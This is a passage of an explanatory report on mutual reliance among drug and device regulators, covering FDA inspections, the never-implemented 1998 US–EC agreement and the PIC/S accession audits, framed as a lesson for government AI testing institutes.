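# How drug and device regulators rely on each other's inspections, and what AI testing would need to do the same

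## What inspectors check, and what it means to rely on another regulator

Drug and device regulators are the government authorities that decide which medicines and medical devices companies may sell in a country, and that oversee the factories that make them. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A regulator's rules apply to every factory that supplies its market, including those abroad, so a plant in India that exports to several countries can expect inspectors from several of them, all checking much the same things. In the first phase of an FDA trial of unannounced visits in India, investigators twice arrived to find another country's regulator already on site, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a study by the audit office of the US Congress.

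Some regulators have therefore agreed to use each other's findings. Government institutes that test advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute, now face a similar question, on a smaller scale, about when one authority can use another's results in place of its own. For medicines, the answer depends a good deal on what an inspection is.

### What a drug inspection examines

The rules for drug factories are called good manufacturing practice (GMP). They are based on the reasoning that a plant with its processes under control will probably keep making acceptable drugs between inspections. *Drug Manufacturing Inspections* (2017), the FDA's instructions to its investigators, divides a factory's work into six systems.

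| System | Some of what investigators check |
|---|---|
| Quality | Whether the quality unit approves procedures, investigates failed batches and follows up complaints |
| Facilities and equipment | Air handling and layout that keep one drug out of another; cleaning; calibration |
| Materials | At least one identity test on every lot of every ingredient; quarantine until release |
| Production | Batch records that staff fill in as they work; actual yield against theoretical yield |
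| Packaging and labelling | Labels issued against labels used; clearing the line between products |
| Laboratory control | Validated test methods; reference standards; stability testing |

Investigators rarely cover all six systems. A full inspection normally covers at least four and an abbreviated one at least two, always including the quality system. Within a system, they check some of the products and generalize from those. A plant should receive and test raw materials the same way for every drug it makes, so sound handling of a few ingredients counts as evidence about the rest. If any one system is out of control, the FDA considers the whole firm out of control.

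An inspection is therefore a sample, so anyone who reads another regulator's report needs to know what the inspectors checked. Finding no problems in two systems is much weaker evidence of compliance than finding none in six.

Investigators record significant deficiencies as "observations" on a document called Form FDA 483, and they have to relate each one to a legal requirement. The FDA tells them not to write "inadequate" without explaining why and how. They then write a full inspection report, and the agency puts the inspection into one of three classes:

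- No action indicated: the investigators found no deficiencies, or only insignificant ones.
- Voluntary action indicated: they found deficiencies, but the FDA leaves it to the firm to correct them.
- Official action indicated: they found deficiencies serious enough to warrant regulatory action.

In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), the shares were 22, 60 and 18 percent, according to the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. So inspectors typically find something wrong, but the inspection ends without enforcement.

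Some regulators also issue a certificate of GMP compliance. In 2020, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, grouped certificates and inspection reports as "work products" that one regulator can pass to another. A certificate gives the conclusion but leaves out most of the evidence, so the recipient can't use it in the same way as a report.

In device factories, inspectors focus on the manufacturer's quality management system, because devices vary too much in technology for the kind of rules on materials and processes that suit tablets. *Good regulatory practices in the regulation of medical products*, from the World Health Organization (WHO), defines this system as the organizational structure, procedures, processes and resources that give adequate confidence in the product. Auditors check how the firm controls its designs and suppliers, and whether a complaint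 from a hospital leads to a correction in the factory. The largest difference from a drug inspection is that a device auditor also examines how the firm arrived at the design, whereas a GMP inspector takes the drug's formula as given.

### Pre-approval, surveillance and for-cause inspections

Before approving a new drug, the FDA may send investigators to a plant named in the application. The FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026) sets four objectives for this visit: to establish whether the plant is ready for commercial production, its methods match the application, the data are reliable, and the firm showed a commitment to quality while developing the drug. The visit leads to a recommendation to grant or withhold approval.

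A surveillance inspection is a routine check of a plant whose drugs are already on the market and of the systems that all those drugs share. A for-cause inspection follows a specific signal, such as a complaint or a recall, or checks that a firm has made the corrections required after earlier enforcement.

Surveillance reports are probably the easiest for another regulator to use, because they describe systems that serve every market the plant supplies. A pre-approval inspection concerns one application to one regulator, but general findings about the plant can still help. When FDA assessors consider whether to visit a plant, they may use a foreign partner's inspection report instead of going, though they still decide on the application themselves.

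The type of visit and the way inspectors conduct it also affect what they find. In fiscal 2025, 8 percent of inspections in China ended in the most serious class, against 21.6 percent in the United States. This gap doesn't show that Chinese plants are cleaner, because for-cause visits turn up more deficiencies and were rarer in China. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, which counts drugs and devices together, lists 7 for-cause visits among 218 inspections in China and 260 among 2,740 in the United States. GAO also reports that the FDA historically announced most of its foreign inspections in advance and relied on the plant to provide an interpreter. Nobody has shown how much of the gap these differences explain, but they are reason enough to ask how a visit was conducted before trusting its result.

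### More factories than inspectors can visit

At the end of fiscal 2025, the FDA listed 5,953 sites that make human drugs for the US market. That year it carried out 1,248 quality inspections, 702 in the United States and 546 abroad, counting surveillance and for-cause visits but not pre-approval ones. Dividing sites by inspections gives an average of 4.8 years between visits, and the average is nearly the same for domestic and foreign sites.

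That average is a poor guide to how often any one plant is inspected, partly because the catalogue includes 1,704 makers of medical gases, nearly all of them American. If we exclude those sites and assume that none of the year's inspections went to them, the average interval drops to 3.4 years.

The bigger problem is that the FDA chooses which plants to visit by risk, not in rotation. Until 2012, US law required an inspection of each domestic plant every two years and set no comparable requirement for foreign plants. Congress then told the agency to choose both by risk. The FDA now ranks plants with a model that includes factors such as the drug's inherent risk, past recalls and the plant's inspection history. Suppose, for illustration, that the 600 riskiest plants get a visit every year. Those visits would take up almost half of the 1,248 inspections, and the remaining 5,353 plants would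 wait an average of more than eight years between visits.

A long gap between inspections may be sensible for a low-risk plant with a good record, but it is harder to defend for a plant with no record. GAO found that postponing inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic increased the number of plants that the FDA had never inspected or had not inspected in five years. That backlog still affected which plants the FDA chose to inspect in 2024.

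Hiring has not solved the problem. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA recruited 105 investigators into its general pool of about 230 positions and lost the same number. In June 2024, seven of the nine investigator posts in its China office were vacant. Device oversight adds to the workload, with 29,178 establishments registered with the FDA in fiscal 2025. Even so, the FDA is among the better-resourced regulators. The National Academies concluded that no regulator has the resources to meet all its responsibilities, and that regulators should therefore make more use of each other's work.

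### Reliance, recognition, equivalence and harmonization

The usual terms for describing reliance between regulators come from WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021). Device regulators have adopted the same approach through their international forum. The forum's guidance, IMDRF (2026), describes reliance as using trusted partners' work to support one's own decisions.

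WHO defines reliance as the act by which one authority "takes into account and gives significant weight to" another's assessments in reaching its own decision. The relying authority remains responsible for that decision. Recognition is more formal. One authority accepts another's decision without further assessment of its own, which usually requires binding legal provisions. Equivalence means that two regulatory systems are strongly similar, and that both sides have established and documented this with objective evidence. Harmonization means making several countries' technical guidelines uniform.

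The four are easy to confuse, so consider an imaginary tablet factory in Ireland that exports to the United States. Irish and American rules both require the factory to investigate a failed batch, in much the same words. That is harmonization, but the FDA cannot tell from matching rules whether an Irish inspector would notice a poor investigation. To find out, it has to study how the Irish inspectorate trains people, how it plans visits, and what its reports contain. If the FDA concludes that Irish inspections give it the information it needs, even though the procedures differ, and the Irish side reaches the same conclusion about FDA inspections, the two systems are equivalent.

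Suppose Irish inspectors visit a factory and report that it closed three investigations of failed batches without finding a cause. If the FDA relies on this report, it weighs the findings with whatever else it knows about the factory, and it may still send its own inspectors. If it recognizes the inspection, it treats the factory as inspected and doesn't send its own inspectors unless it has a reason the agreement allows.

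From March 2020, when travel had largely stopped, the FDA read reports from a wide range of foreign inspectorates. According to GAO, it used them together with information from other sources. It could substitute a foreign report for its own inspection only where it had a mutual recognition agreement, a binding agreement in which each side accepts specified findings of the other.

Even then, the FDA accepts less than WHO's definition of recognition suggests. WHO writes of accepting another regulator's decision, while the FDA says mutual recognition agreements allow regulators to rely on each other's "factual findings". In the Irish case, the FDA would accept as fact that three investigations ended without finding a cause, but it could decide for itself how serious this is and what should happen to the factory. The agency's outcome figures for fiscal 2025 include 61 inspections by foreign partners,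 sorted into the same three American classes as its own. The National Academies point out that two regulators can read the same report and reach different decisions.

A certificate is enough for a regulator that accepts another's decision, but a regulator that accepts only the facts needs the full report, and reports contain trade secrets. The National Academies thought recognition was possible only where regulators exchange complete and essentially unredacted reports, which requires legal permission to share them.

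Not every arrangement needs all four elements. WHO says that mutual recognition usually requires regulators to show first that their systems are equivalent, and warns that such agreements take considerable time and resources to set up. One-way reliance is less demanding, and a country may rely on a regulator whose rules differ from its own, so long as the other system is at least as good. WHO advocates reliance as well as defining it, and many of the savings it describes are expected rather than measured. It does ask regulators to track the costs and time that reliance saves them.

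### Who assesses whom

Before one regulator can rely on an inspectorate, somebody has to find out whether that inspectorate is any good. The main arrangements give this job to different people:

- Under the 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Community, the FDA and the European authorities were to assess each other. They never put the agreement fully into effect.
- In the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a non-binding arrangement, inspectorates assess applicants and fellow members.
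- For the 2017 agreement between the United States and the European Union, the FDA assessed the inspectorate of each member state, and the Europeans assessed the FDA.
- In the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), regulators assess auditing organizations, most of them private companies, and these audit the manufacturers.
- Under WHO's schemes, WHO assesses a regulator, and countries with few inspectors can then use that regulator's work without offering anything in return.

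## The 1998 US–EC agreement on drug inspections and why it was never fully implemented

In 1997 the FDA inspected 390 foreign drug firms but couldn't keep up with imports. FDA deputy commissioner Holston told Congress in *Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)* (1998) that the agency had more than doubled its foreign drug inspections since the early 1990s but lacked the capacity to inspect foreign firms as often as would be best. The FDA already had agreements on drug inspections with Switzerland, Sweden and Canada when, in the early 1990s, it began discussing a similar one with the European Commission, the executive of what was then the European Community.

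In 1993 the Community set out to sign mutual recognition agreements with its main trading partners, covering many kinds of regulated goods. Its trade officials took over the drug negotiations from the officials who handled medicines. The arrangement between regulators became one of six annexes to a trade agreement, alongside others on telecommunications equipment, recreational boats and medical devices. The two sides signed the agreement in May 1998, and it took effect on 1 December.

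### The design of the annex

The drug annex started with a three-year transition in which each side would assess the other. This was the FDA's main condition. According to the FDA's *Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice Inspection Reports* (1998), the regulation that put the agreement into US law, early discussions had not considered a transition, and the agency worried that the first drafts would not protect American consumers.

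The test was equivalence, which required adequate information from the other side's reports but not identical procedures. Under the *Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)*, an inspectorate had to satisfy a list of criteria and also show "a demonstrated pattern of consistent performance" in meeting them. The criteria came under seven headings:

- Legal authority, including powers to enter plants, copy documents, take samples and remove drugs from the market.
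- Professional standards and protection against conflicts of interest.
- Administration, which covered inspectors' qualifications and training, and whether there were enough of them.
- The conduct of inspections, from preparation to the written report and follow-up visits.
- Enforcement that corrects violations and prevents new ones.
- Surveillance, such as sampling, recall monitoring and routine inspections.
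- Extra requirements for pre-approval inspections, such as the ability to verify that the data in a drug application are authentic.

The regulators would gather evidence by exchanging inspection reports, training together and inspecting some plants jointly. A committee in which the FDA and the Community each had one vote would then agree on a list of equivalent authorities. Both had to vote in favour, so the FDA could veto any European inspectorate. The committee could also limit a listing to certain products or types of inspection. For example, it could have accepted Sweden for routine inspections of tablet factories and rejected it for everything else. A rejected authority would get an explanation detailed enough to show it how to qualify.

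Once the transition ended, the FDA could ask a listed authority, such as Ireland's, for its report on a tablet factory. The Irish authority would have 60 days to send the report, or 90 if it had to inspect the factory first. The FDA would "normally" endorse the report, including its conclusion on whether the factory complied with GMP. If the report was inconsistent, or if defective tablets had turned up on the market, the FDA could ask for clarification and then for another inspection. If the two sides still disagreed, the FDA could send its own investigators.

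A separate safeguard clause let the importing country stop shipments at the border whenever it thought this was necessary to protect health. Either side could also challenge an authority's place on the list. If the joint committees couldn't agree on what to do, the authority was removed from the list until they did.

These terms left the FDA free to act on its own judgement. But nearly all the work came before any savings, and most of it fell on the FDA, which had 15 national systems to assess while the Europeans had one. The annex required both sides to finish the assessments only as fast as their resources allowed. Holston told Congress that the FDA had warned the Community about its resources and had committed to the work only on that basis. She added that the assessments might go too slowly for the Commission and the industry.

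### What congressional auditors found in 1999

Members of Congress were concerned that the FDA couldn't say how it would carry out the assessments or what they would cost, and they asked GAO to investigate. GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a letter of 26 February, reported that the FDA had no comprehensive plan nearly three months into the transition. The FDA's timetable called for the plan around July 1998, but staff didn't start on it until January 1999. Officials said they had been busy with the regulation, and that planning sooner might have looked like prejudging its outcome, but GAO pointed out that the timetable had scheduled the plan several months before the final regulation.

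By April the FDA had a plan, which GAO described in a second letter in August. The agency would first read each country's laws, inspection procedures and training requirements, then visit to check that the authorities followed them, and finally assess how well their inspectors worked. If it found a serious deficiency at any stage, it would stop until the country had corrected the problem. The FDA had also described its own system under each criterion as a benchmark.

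The plan didn't explain how to use the roughly 30 criteria to decide whether a country's system was equivalent. For "appropriate staffing", for example, the FDA could compare its own staffing with Portugal's, but it hadn't decided how large a difference would matter. Officials acknowledged that they hadn't yet identified which features of the American system a country must share to count as equivalent. The assessment teams would work this out while assessing the first countries and record their reasoning for later ones.

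GAO thought the FDA should settle the method beforehand, so that it would judge every country in the same way. The FDA responded by holding back all final judgements until the end of the three-year transition, when it could review the early ones. This may have been fair to the countries, but it meant that the FDA could not replace any of its own inspections with another inspectorate's until the transition ended.

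The FDA estimated the cost at about $10 million over four years, most of it for 125 staff-years. The transition accounted for 105 of these, with the annual number rising from about 17 in the first year to 46 in the third. That is an average of seven staff-years per country, though the total also covers work such as training and committee meetings. The estimate was rough because the FDA had no system for tracking staff time and had based its figure for past spending, about $3 million since 1994, largely on participants' memories. Congress had provided no extra money, so the start-up costs had to come out of the existing budget.

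The two sides had also failed to agree on what GMP meant. The American definition covers the methods, facilities and controls that ensure a drug is safe and has the right identity, strength, quality and purity. The European one describes GMP as the part of quality assurance that keeps production consistent and makes the product match its authorized specifications. In June 1999 they settled on including both definitions in the text, each attributed to its own side. FDA officials told GAO that identical definitions weren't essential, because they were comparing regulatory systems. This fit the annex's idea of equivalence, but it made a clear method for comparing the systems more important.

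### The consumer groups' objections

Consumer groups attacked the agreement on several grounds, and their complaint about the criteria was close to GAO's. Public Citizen (2000), an American advocacy group, wrote to the FDA that the criteria were "strikingly vague". One criterion was whether an authority has the power to inspect, but Public Citizen wanted to know how often it inspects, what share of plants it reaches, how long its inspectors stay and whether it punishes similar violations as severely as the FDA.

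The annex partly addresses this, since it requires consistent performance and lists routine inspections among the criteria. But it gives no numbers, and in August 1999 the FDA had none either.

The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a coalition of 65 American and European groups, rejected equivalence for health and safety rules. TACD (2001) gave the example of a country that requires fabrics to withstand 200 degrees before catching fire. If the country accepts as equivalent any foreign standard within ten percent of its own, fabrics that burn at 180 degrees can enter its market, and its own rule no longer protects anyone. The coalition also feared that governments would hesitate to improve a standard if the change might undo an equivalence finding.

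The FDA had already answered similar criticism in 1998. Holston testified that the agreement did not change the FDA's requirements. In its regulation, the agency added that harmonization often raises standards, because when regulators discuss why one of them has a rule, they may all adopt it.

Whether the textile example applies to drug inspections depends on whose rules the inspectors use. TACD said they would use the exporting country's rules. The European Commission's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRAs) and Key Elements* (2004), a status table, supports this, listing the standard for inspections as the exporting side's GMP together with the specific requirements of the drug's marketing authorization. The FDA had defined a mutual recognition agreement as one where "the requirements being met are those of the importing country". Both can be true if a French inspector applies French rules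 and the FDA then checks the facts in the report against American ones. This works only if the report contains the facts the FDA needs, and a French inspector has little reason to record facts that only American rules require. So the objection had some force, although it was a stronger argument against accepting foreign inspectors' conclusions than against using their evidence.

The groups also worried about accountability and secrecy. The joint committee would meet in private. At a public meeting in December 1999, FDA officials said they would announce a finding of equivalence, with reasons, after making it, but if they turned a country down, they would tell only that country. Public Citizen noted that the FDA's procedure for judging foreign food-safety systems did let the public comment before a final decision. It also asked whether Americans could still read inspection reports and warning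 letters once foreign authorities were writing them.

In its replies to comments on the regulation, the FDA (1998) promised to hold public meetings and to release the file behind each equivalence decision, except for trade secrets and other protected material. It said it would also consider how open a foreign authority was, and might refuse one that was too opaque to assess. It declined to put consumer or industry representatives on the committees because, it said, the agreement was between governments. Public Citizen had wanted a chance to object before each decision, which these commitments did not provide.

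Finally, TACD feared that the Office of the US Trade Representative, which normally cast the US vote on the committee overseeing the whole agreement, would put trade ahead of health. The FDA had the better argument here, because it had a written agreement with the trade office that the FDA would speak and vote on anything within its authority. Holston acknowledged that European trade negotiators had at times assumed that trade came first, but said that the American trade agencies had respected the FDA's independence. TACD also mentioned the FDA's agreement with the trade office, and objected that other US regulators hadn't obtained one.

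### How the transition ended

By March 2001, according to TACD, the FDA had admitted that it could finish assessing only one country, the United Kingdom, by the deadline. The agency cited a lack of resources and a lack of cooperation from European regulators. TACD opposed the agreement, but its account fits what Holston had told Congress to expect.

The transition period ended on 30 November 2001, and the two sides made no decision to extend it. Three years later, the European Commission reported "little activity" since the period ended. It had asked the FDA several times for a programme to evaluate the member states, most recently in March 2003, and the FDA still seemed to be considering the request. The two sides did set up a working system for alerting each other to quality defects and recalls.

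The Commission had other agreements on drug inspections, and by October 2004 all of them were running.

| Partner | In force | Status for human medicines, October 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | January 1999 | Operating from the start |
| Switzerland | June 2002 | Operating from the start, with no transition |
| Canada | November 1998 | Operating since February 2003, after an extended transition |
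| Japan | January 2002 | Operating since May 2004, for a limited range of products |
| United States | December 1998 | Transition over, no exchange of reports for endorsement |

European inspectorates could evidently satisfy other regulators over time, but most of these agreements required less than the American annex. Under them, the authorities exchanged certificates of GMP compliance, and a partner had to give a reason to get a full inspection report. The American annex had no certificates and relied on full inspection reports, including any trade secrets in them.

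FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) says that the annex "was never fully implemented" but doesn't say why. FDA nevertheless kept the 1998 regulations until February 2026, when its *Revocation of Regulations Regarding the Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026) withdrew them, partly because an amended annex of 2017 had superseded them.

Four causes appear in the documents, and the evidence for them differs:

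- **Cost.** This is the best-attested cause of the missed deadline. The FDA warned about its resources before the transition began, GAO recorded the size of the task, and TACD reported that the agency blamed resources when it fell behind.
- **Differences among member states.** The Community set the general rules, but each country had some discretion in applying them, so the FDA couldn't assess one inspectorate and assume the rest were similar. Pharmaceutical Technology's *EU–US Mutual Recognition Agreement on GMP Inspections* (2017), a trade-press article, calls the competence of the national authorities the FDA's main concern. It says that this became critical when ten more countries, most of them formerly communist, joined the EU in 2004. Enlargement can't explain a deadline missed in 2001, but it did make restarting the work harder, because the FDA now had 25 countries to assess.
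- **Confidential business information.** The same article names this as a main issue for both sides. In 1998 the FDA expected each member state to protect manufacturers' secrets under its own laws.
- **American law.** Until 2012 the FDA generally needed a company's consent to give its trade secrets to a foreign government. Without it, the agency had to black out those parts of its reports.

The last two obstacles would probably have held up the exchange of reports even if the FDA had finished its assessments on time. More staff would have helped the agency meet the deadline, but wouldn't have allowed it to send complete reports to Europe.

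### Sharing information without equivalence

After the transition period lapsed, the regulators turned to smaller arrangements that didn't require either side to judge the other's regulatory system equivalent to its own. TACD had recommended something similar, since it preferred non-binding cooperation to mutual recognition.

In September 2003 the FDA exchanged letters with the Commission and the European medicines agency, then called the EMEA. The FDA's letter (2003) lists what they could share, including inspection reports, test results, recall information and notice of upcoming regulatory action. Each promised not to disclose the other's confidential material. The arrangement ran for an initial two years and created no legal obligations, and American law still limited what the FDA could send. The arrangement also left out the European national inspectorates, which carried out the inspections.

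An event the following year showed why early information matters. On 5 October 2004 Britain's medicines regulator suspended the licence of a Liverpool plant where the American company Chiron made flu vaccine. The United States had expected about half of its supply that winter to come from the plant. The FDA had known since August that some batches were contaminated, but the suspension took it by surprise. It sent its own inspectors to Liverpool and, within two weeks, concluded that it couldn't vouch for the vaccine either.

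The two regulators therefore agreed about the plant, but the FDA learned of the British decision too late to prepare for it. The 2003 letters covered this kind of news, but the British regulator wasn't a party to them. Earlier warning wouldn't have made the vaccine usable, though it would have given American officials more time to look for doses elsewhere.

The FDA and its European and Australian counterparts also began to work together on inspections. From late 2008 to the end of 2010, they ran a pilot on plants that make active ingredients, the substances that give a medicine its effect. They compared lists of the plants they planned to visit, exchanged reports and inspected some plants jointly. The pilot took much less preparation than the 1998 annex, because a regulator could read a partner's report on one plant without first deciding whether the partner's whole system was equivalent.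 It also let each regulator see directly how the others' inspectors worked. Pharmaceutical Technology credits joint inspections, work sharing and regular meetings about inspection plans with helping to build trust in the years before 2017.

Congress began to remove the legal obstacle in 2012 by allowing the FDA to share certain trade secrets from drug inspections without the company's consent. The agency must first certify that the foreign government has the authority and demonstrated ability to protect such secrets, and then obtain its written commitment to do so. Those steps took years. In early 2017, most EU countries could send the FDA complete inspection reports, but the FDA was still blacking out trade secrets in the reports it sent them.

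## PIC/S and the Joint Audit Programme: inspectorates that audit each other

While the FDA and the European Commission were trying to make a binding agreement work, many European inspectorates already belonged to PIC/S, an arrangement that was no longer binding. PIC/S admits an inspectorate only after other members have audited it, but members don't have to accept each other's reports. The European Joint Audit Programme (JAP) uses nearly the same audit among countries that are legally required to accept each other's inspections.

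### From treaty to voluntary scheme

In 1970 the European Free Trade Association, a trade bloc that then included Britain and Switzerland, drew up the Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention, a treaty between governments to recognise each other's inspections. It grew from ten countries to 18, but European law then prevented it from admitting more. Several members belonged to the European Community, where only the Commission could make such agreements with outside countries, and the Commission was not a party to the convention.

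In 1995 they got around this by setting up PIC/S, which inspectorates join in place of governments. Members don't sign a treaty, so the Commission's powers don't apply. Unlike the convention, the scheme doesn't oblige members to recognize each other's inspections. PIC/S's *Revision of the PIC Scheme* (2026) draws the same contrast between the two. The revised text, in force since 2 November 2026, puts more emphasis on relying on other members' inspections but remains legally non-binding.

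PIC/S has 57 members. Jordan's regulator joined most recently, on 1 January 2026, and was the first to do so since Bulgaria's and Saudi Arabia's in July 2023. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan applied during 2025. Ghana, the United Arab Emirates, Nigeria, Tanzania, Rwanda and Senegal are at a preparatory stage, according to PIC/S (2026). China's national regulator applied in September 2023 but is not yet a member, and India has not joined. Foreign regulators make some of their longest trips to inspect factories in these two countries.

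### How an inspectorate joins

PIC/S's *Guidelines for Accession to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2025) set out the procedure:

1. **Pre-accession.** This step is optional and lasts up to two years. PIC/S compares the inspectorate's system with its audit checklist and points out the gaps. It doesn't advise the inspectorate on closing them or check whether it has.
2. **Application.** The inspectorate fills in a questionnaire, assesses itself against the checklist and attaches its laws and procedures, mostly in English. If several authorities share the work, they apply together and state who does what.
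3. **Review.** The PIC/S committee, on which every member sits, appoints a rapporteur to lead the assessment. This is an official from a member authority, who studies the documents with one or more co-rapporteurs and asks for whatever is missing.
4. **Visit.** An audit team meets the managers and inspectors, checks that they follow the procedures they submitted, and watches them carry out two or more factory inspections.
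5. **Corrective action.** The team reports what the applicant needs to fix, and the applicant responds with a plan and a timetable. The committee can ask for another visit to see whether the changes have happened.
6. **Decision.** Every member has to consent. If the committee turns an applicant down, it explains why at a hearing.

The process should take no more than six years from the day PIC/S accepts the application, although the committee can allow exceptions. An applicant can pause this time limit for up to 12 months, for example while its parliament changes the law. If most of its inspectors leave, the applicant has to apply again.

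An application to PIC/S cost 24,000 Swiss francs in 2025. PIC/S says it charged 10,400 francs in 2024, before it introduced fees that vary with the size of the member. Applicants also pay an annual fee and cover flights, hotels and meals for the audit team and one trainee auditor.

Joining PIC/S usually takes three to six years, according to the *Compliance* page on its website. Applicants have to translate documents, train inspectors and give local manufacturers time to meet the PIC/S guide to GMP. The committee also meets only twice a year.

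Jordan's case was typical. Its regulator applied in January 2021, and PIC/S appointed auditors from Denmark, Hungary and Brazil that September. The visit took place in April 2025, and the committee accepted Jordan in November.

Armenia had a worse experience. One of its authorities applied in September 2017, and more than six years later, in November 2023, the committee decided to tell it to prepare a new application jointly with the other Armenian authorities that oversee GMP, according to PIC/S's *2023 Annual Report* (2024). Requiring a joint application is still sensible, because inspectors who find a serious violation can't do much about it if the power to act lies with another body that PIC/S has never examined.

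### The shared audit checklist

PIC/S, the European programme and Canada all use versions of one checklist, which Health Canada first wrote to evaluate partners for its mutual recognition agreements. Health Canada's *Mutual Recognition Agreement Evaluation Guide of Good Manufacturing Practices Compliance Programs* (2021) and the PIC/S checklist (2022) each have 78 numbered indicators. These cover mostly the same topics as the roughly 30 criteria in the 1998 US–EC annex, but in more detail.

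The indicators fall into 11 groups, from legislation to the inspectorate's own quality management. Within these groups, the checklist ranks some topics as critical, some as very important and a few as important. The eight critical topics account for 48 of the 78 indicators.

| Critical topic | Indicators | Something auditors look for | Where they look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | 21 | Inspectors may enter a factory at any reasonable time | Documents |
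| GMP rules | 2 | The rules cover everything from premises to recalls | Documents |
| Conduct of inspections | 5 | Inspectors assess the critical stages of manufacturing | Documents, observed inspections |
| Handling of violations | 5 | Procedures and records for recalls, seizures and prosecutions | Documents, inspectorate |
| Alerts | 1 | The authority can send and receive warnings about defective drugs | Documents, inspectorate |
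| Access to laboratories | 3 | A qualified laboratory can run the official tests | Documents, laboratory, inspectorate |
| Complaints | 4 | Staff investigate high-risk complaints immediately | Documents, inspectorate |
| Quality management | 7 | Managers review the system's performance every year | Documents, inspectorate, laboratory |

Auditors can settle 31 of the 78 indicators from documents alone, including all 21 on legal powers, and only 13 involve watching an inspection. Those 13 deserve more weight than the others because a country can copy another's drug law in a year, but its inspectors may take much longer to learn to recognize a poor investigation of a failed batch.

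Auditors decide whether the inspectorate meets each indicator, and they don't add up points. *Blank Laboratory Audit Report Template* (2018), a copy of the European report form posted online, has space for auditors to list the indicators that an inspectorate meets only partly or not at all, note how important each one is, and give a verdict of equivalent or not equivalent. As in the 1998 annex, equivalent systems needn't be identical.

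The checklist doesn't set how many unmet indicators should make an inspectorate fail. Suppose auditors find that a country has no procedure for companies to appeal, an important indicator, and that its recall records are patchy, a critical one. The recall records matter more, but the auditors still have to judge whether the two problems together justify a negative verdict. GAO criticized the FDA in 1999 for leaving the same kind of judgement open. PIC/S and the Europeans have reduced the problem by agreeing on what evidence to collect, but they leave the final judgement to the auditors and the committees that review their reports.

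The standard behind an indicator also varies a little with the purpose of the audit. Under the interpretation guide that PIC/S (2020) issued for auditors, European auditors measure an inspectorate against EU law, while PIC/S auditors use the PIC/S guide to GMP or an equivalent.

### Two indicators in practice

Indicator 31 is whether the inspectorate has enough inspectors to carry out its inspection programme. The FDA had no clear test for this in 1999. PIC/S avoids the problem by comparing an inspectorate's staffing with its own plan rather than with another country's staffing.

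An auditor would ask for:

- the inspection plan, with the interval set for each factory;
- each inspector's record of planned and completed inspections;
- the list of overdue inspections;
- evidence that inspectors finish related work, such as reports;
- an account of their other duties.

If an inspectorate with ten inspectors planned 120 inspections last year and completed 80, the auditor would want to know which 40 factories were not inspected, how long they had already waited, and whether ten people with other duties could have done 120 inspections. A large backlog suggests the inspectorate is short of staff, but the cause could also be poor planning or several months lost to a pandemic.

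With this method, an inspectorate can look well staffed by planning very few inspections. Other indicators limit this by requiring a risk-based schedule, but the checklist sets no minimum frequency for any kind of factory. Public Citizen's complaint about the 1998 criteria also partly applies to this checklist, because auditors ask how often an authority inspects but have no common figure to compare the answer with.

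Indicator 47 is that inspectors go into appropriate depth, which auditors can check only by accompanying an inspection. Under the guide, they should verify that inspectors pursue significant problems and don't dwell on trivial ones. For a related indicator, on whether findings are factual, auditors note when an inspector spots a problem, what questions follow and how the discussion with the company goes.

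An inspector at a factory that makes injections might find a missing signature in a cleaning log in the morning. Later she finds a batch that failed its sterility test, which the company blamed on a laboratory error without evidence. A good inspector would change her plan, ask for the laboratory's records and find out whether other batches had similar failures. If she spent the afternoon on the signature instead, the auditors should mark her inspectorate down, however well she wrote the report. They would also check whether the report's overall conclusion fits the findings.

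This is probably the most informative part of the audit, but two inspections can't represent a whole inspectorate, and the inspectors know they are being watched. An inspectorate may also assign its best people to the visits auditors attend. Earlier reports help with some of this, and auditors can use them for several indicators, but a report won't reveal a problem the inspector missed.

### Reassessment, joint visits and training

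For many years PIC/S assessed only new applicants, and nobody had assessed the founding members. In 2000 it began to reassess existing members with the same tools it uses for applicants. Its 2023 annual report lists reassessments of six authorities, including the FDA and the Japanese authorities. Information from other inspectorates can also trigger a reassessment.

PIC/S accepts some audits by others in place of its own. If two of its members have assessed an applicant under other programmes within the past five years, the committee can let the rapporteur work from their reports and waive the visit. The applicant must supply those reports, including the ones on observed inspections. Auditors may also skip much of the laboratory check if an accreditation body has examined the laboratory in the past five years and covered all the tests the regulator needs.

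Bulgaria's accession shows how shared audits can reduce duplicate work. European auditors had examined its inspectorate in 2017, and PIC/S used their report to shorten its own assessment after Bulgaria applied in 2018. Officials from France and Portugal reviewed the file with help from Canadian and American colleagues. In February 2023 Bulgaria hosted one audit team, where it might have hosted three, because the visit served PIC/S, the European Medicines Agency and Canada, which was evaluating Bulgaria for its own mutual recognition agreement. Accession still took almost five years, partly because the pandemic had postponed the visit.

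Between audits, inspectors see each other's work through joint visits. PIC/S forms groups of three inspectors from three countries, who inspect a factory in each country in turn. A Danish inspector might lead the visit in Denmark, accompanied by an Australian and a Korean, and then observe each of them leading a visit in their own country. The inspectors don't pass or fail, but they find out whether they would all notice the same problems and consider them equally serious, which is hard to learn from reading a foreign procedure manual.

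PIC/S also runs an annual seminar, expert groups on subjects such as active ingredients, and an online academy for inspectors. About 130 inspectors from 46 authorities attended the 2023 seminar in Bangkok. PIC/S and the European programme jointly train the people who audit inspectorates, so that both sides apply the checklist in the same way.

All this takes time and money. PIC/S normally expects each member to attend two committee meetings, one seminar, three expert meetings and two or three joint visits a year. Each lasts one to three days and is usually abroad. Auditors check that an applicant has the budget for this and for sending its own staff to assess other inspectorates. This is hardest for small regulators, which have the fewest inspectors and so the most to gain from using other regulators' reports.

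### The Joint Audit Programme

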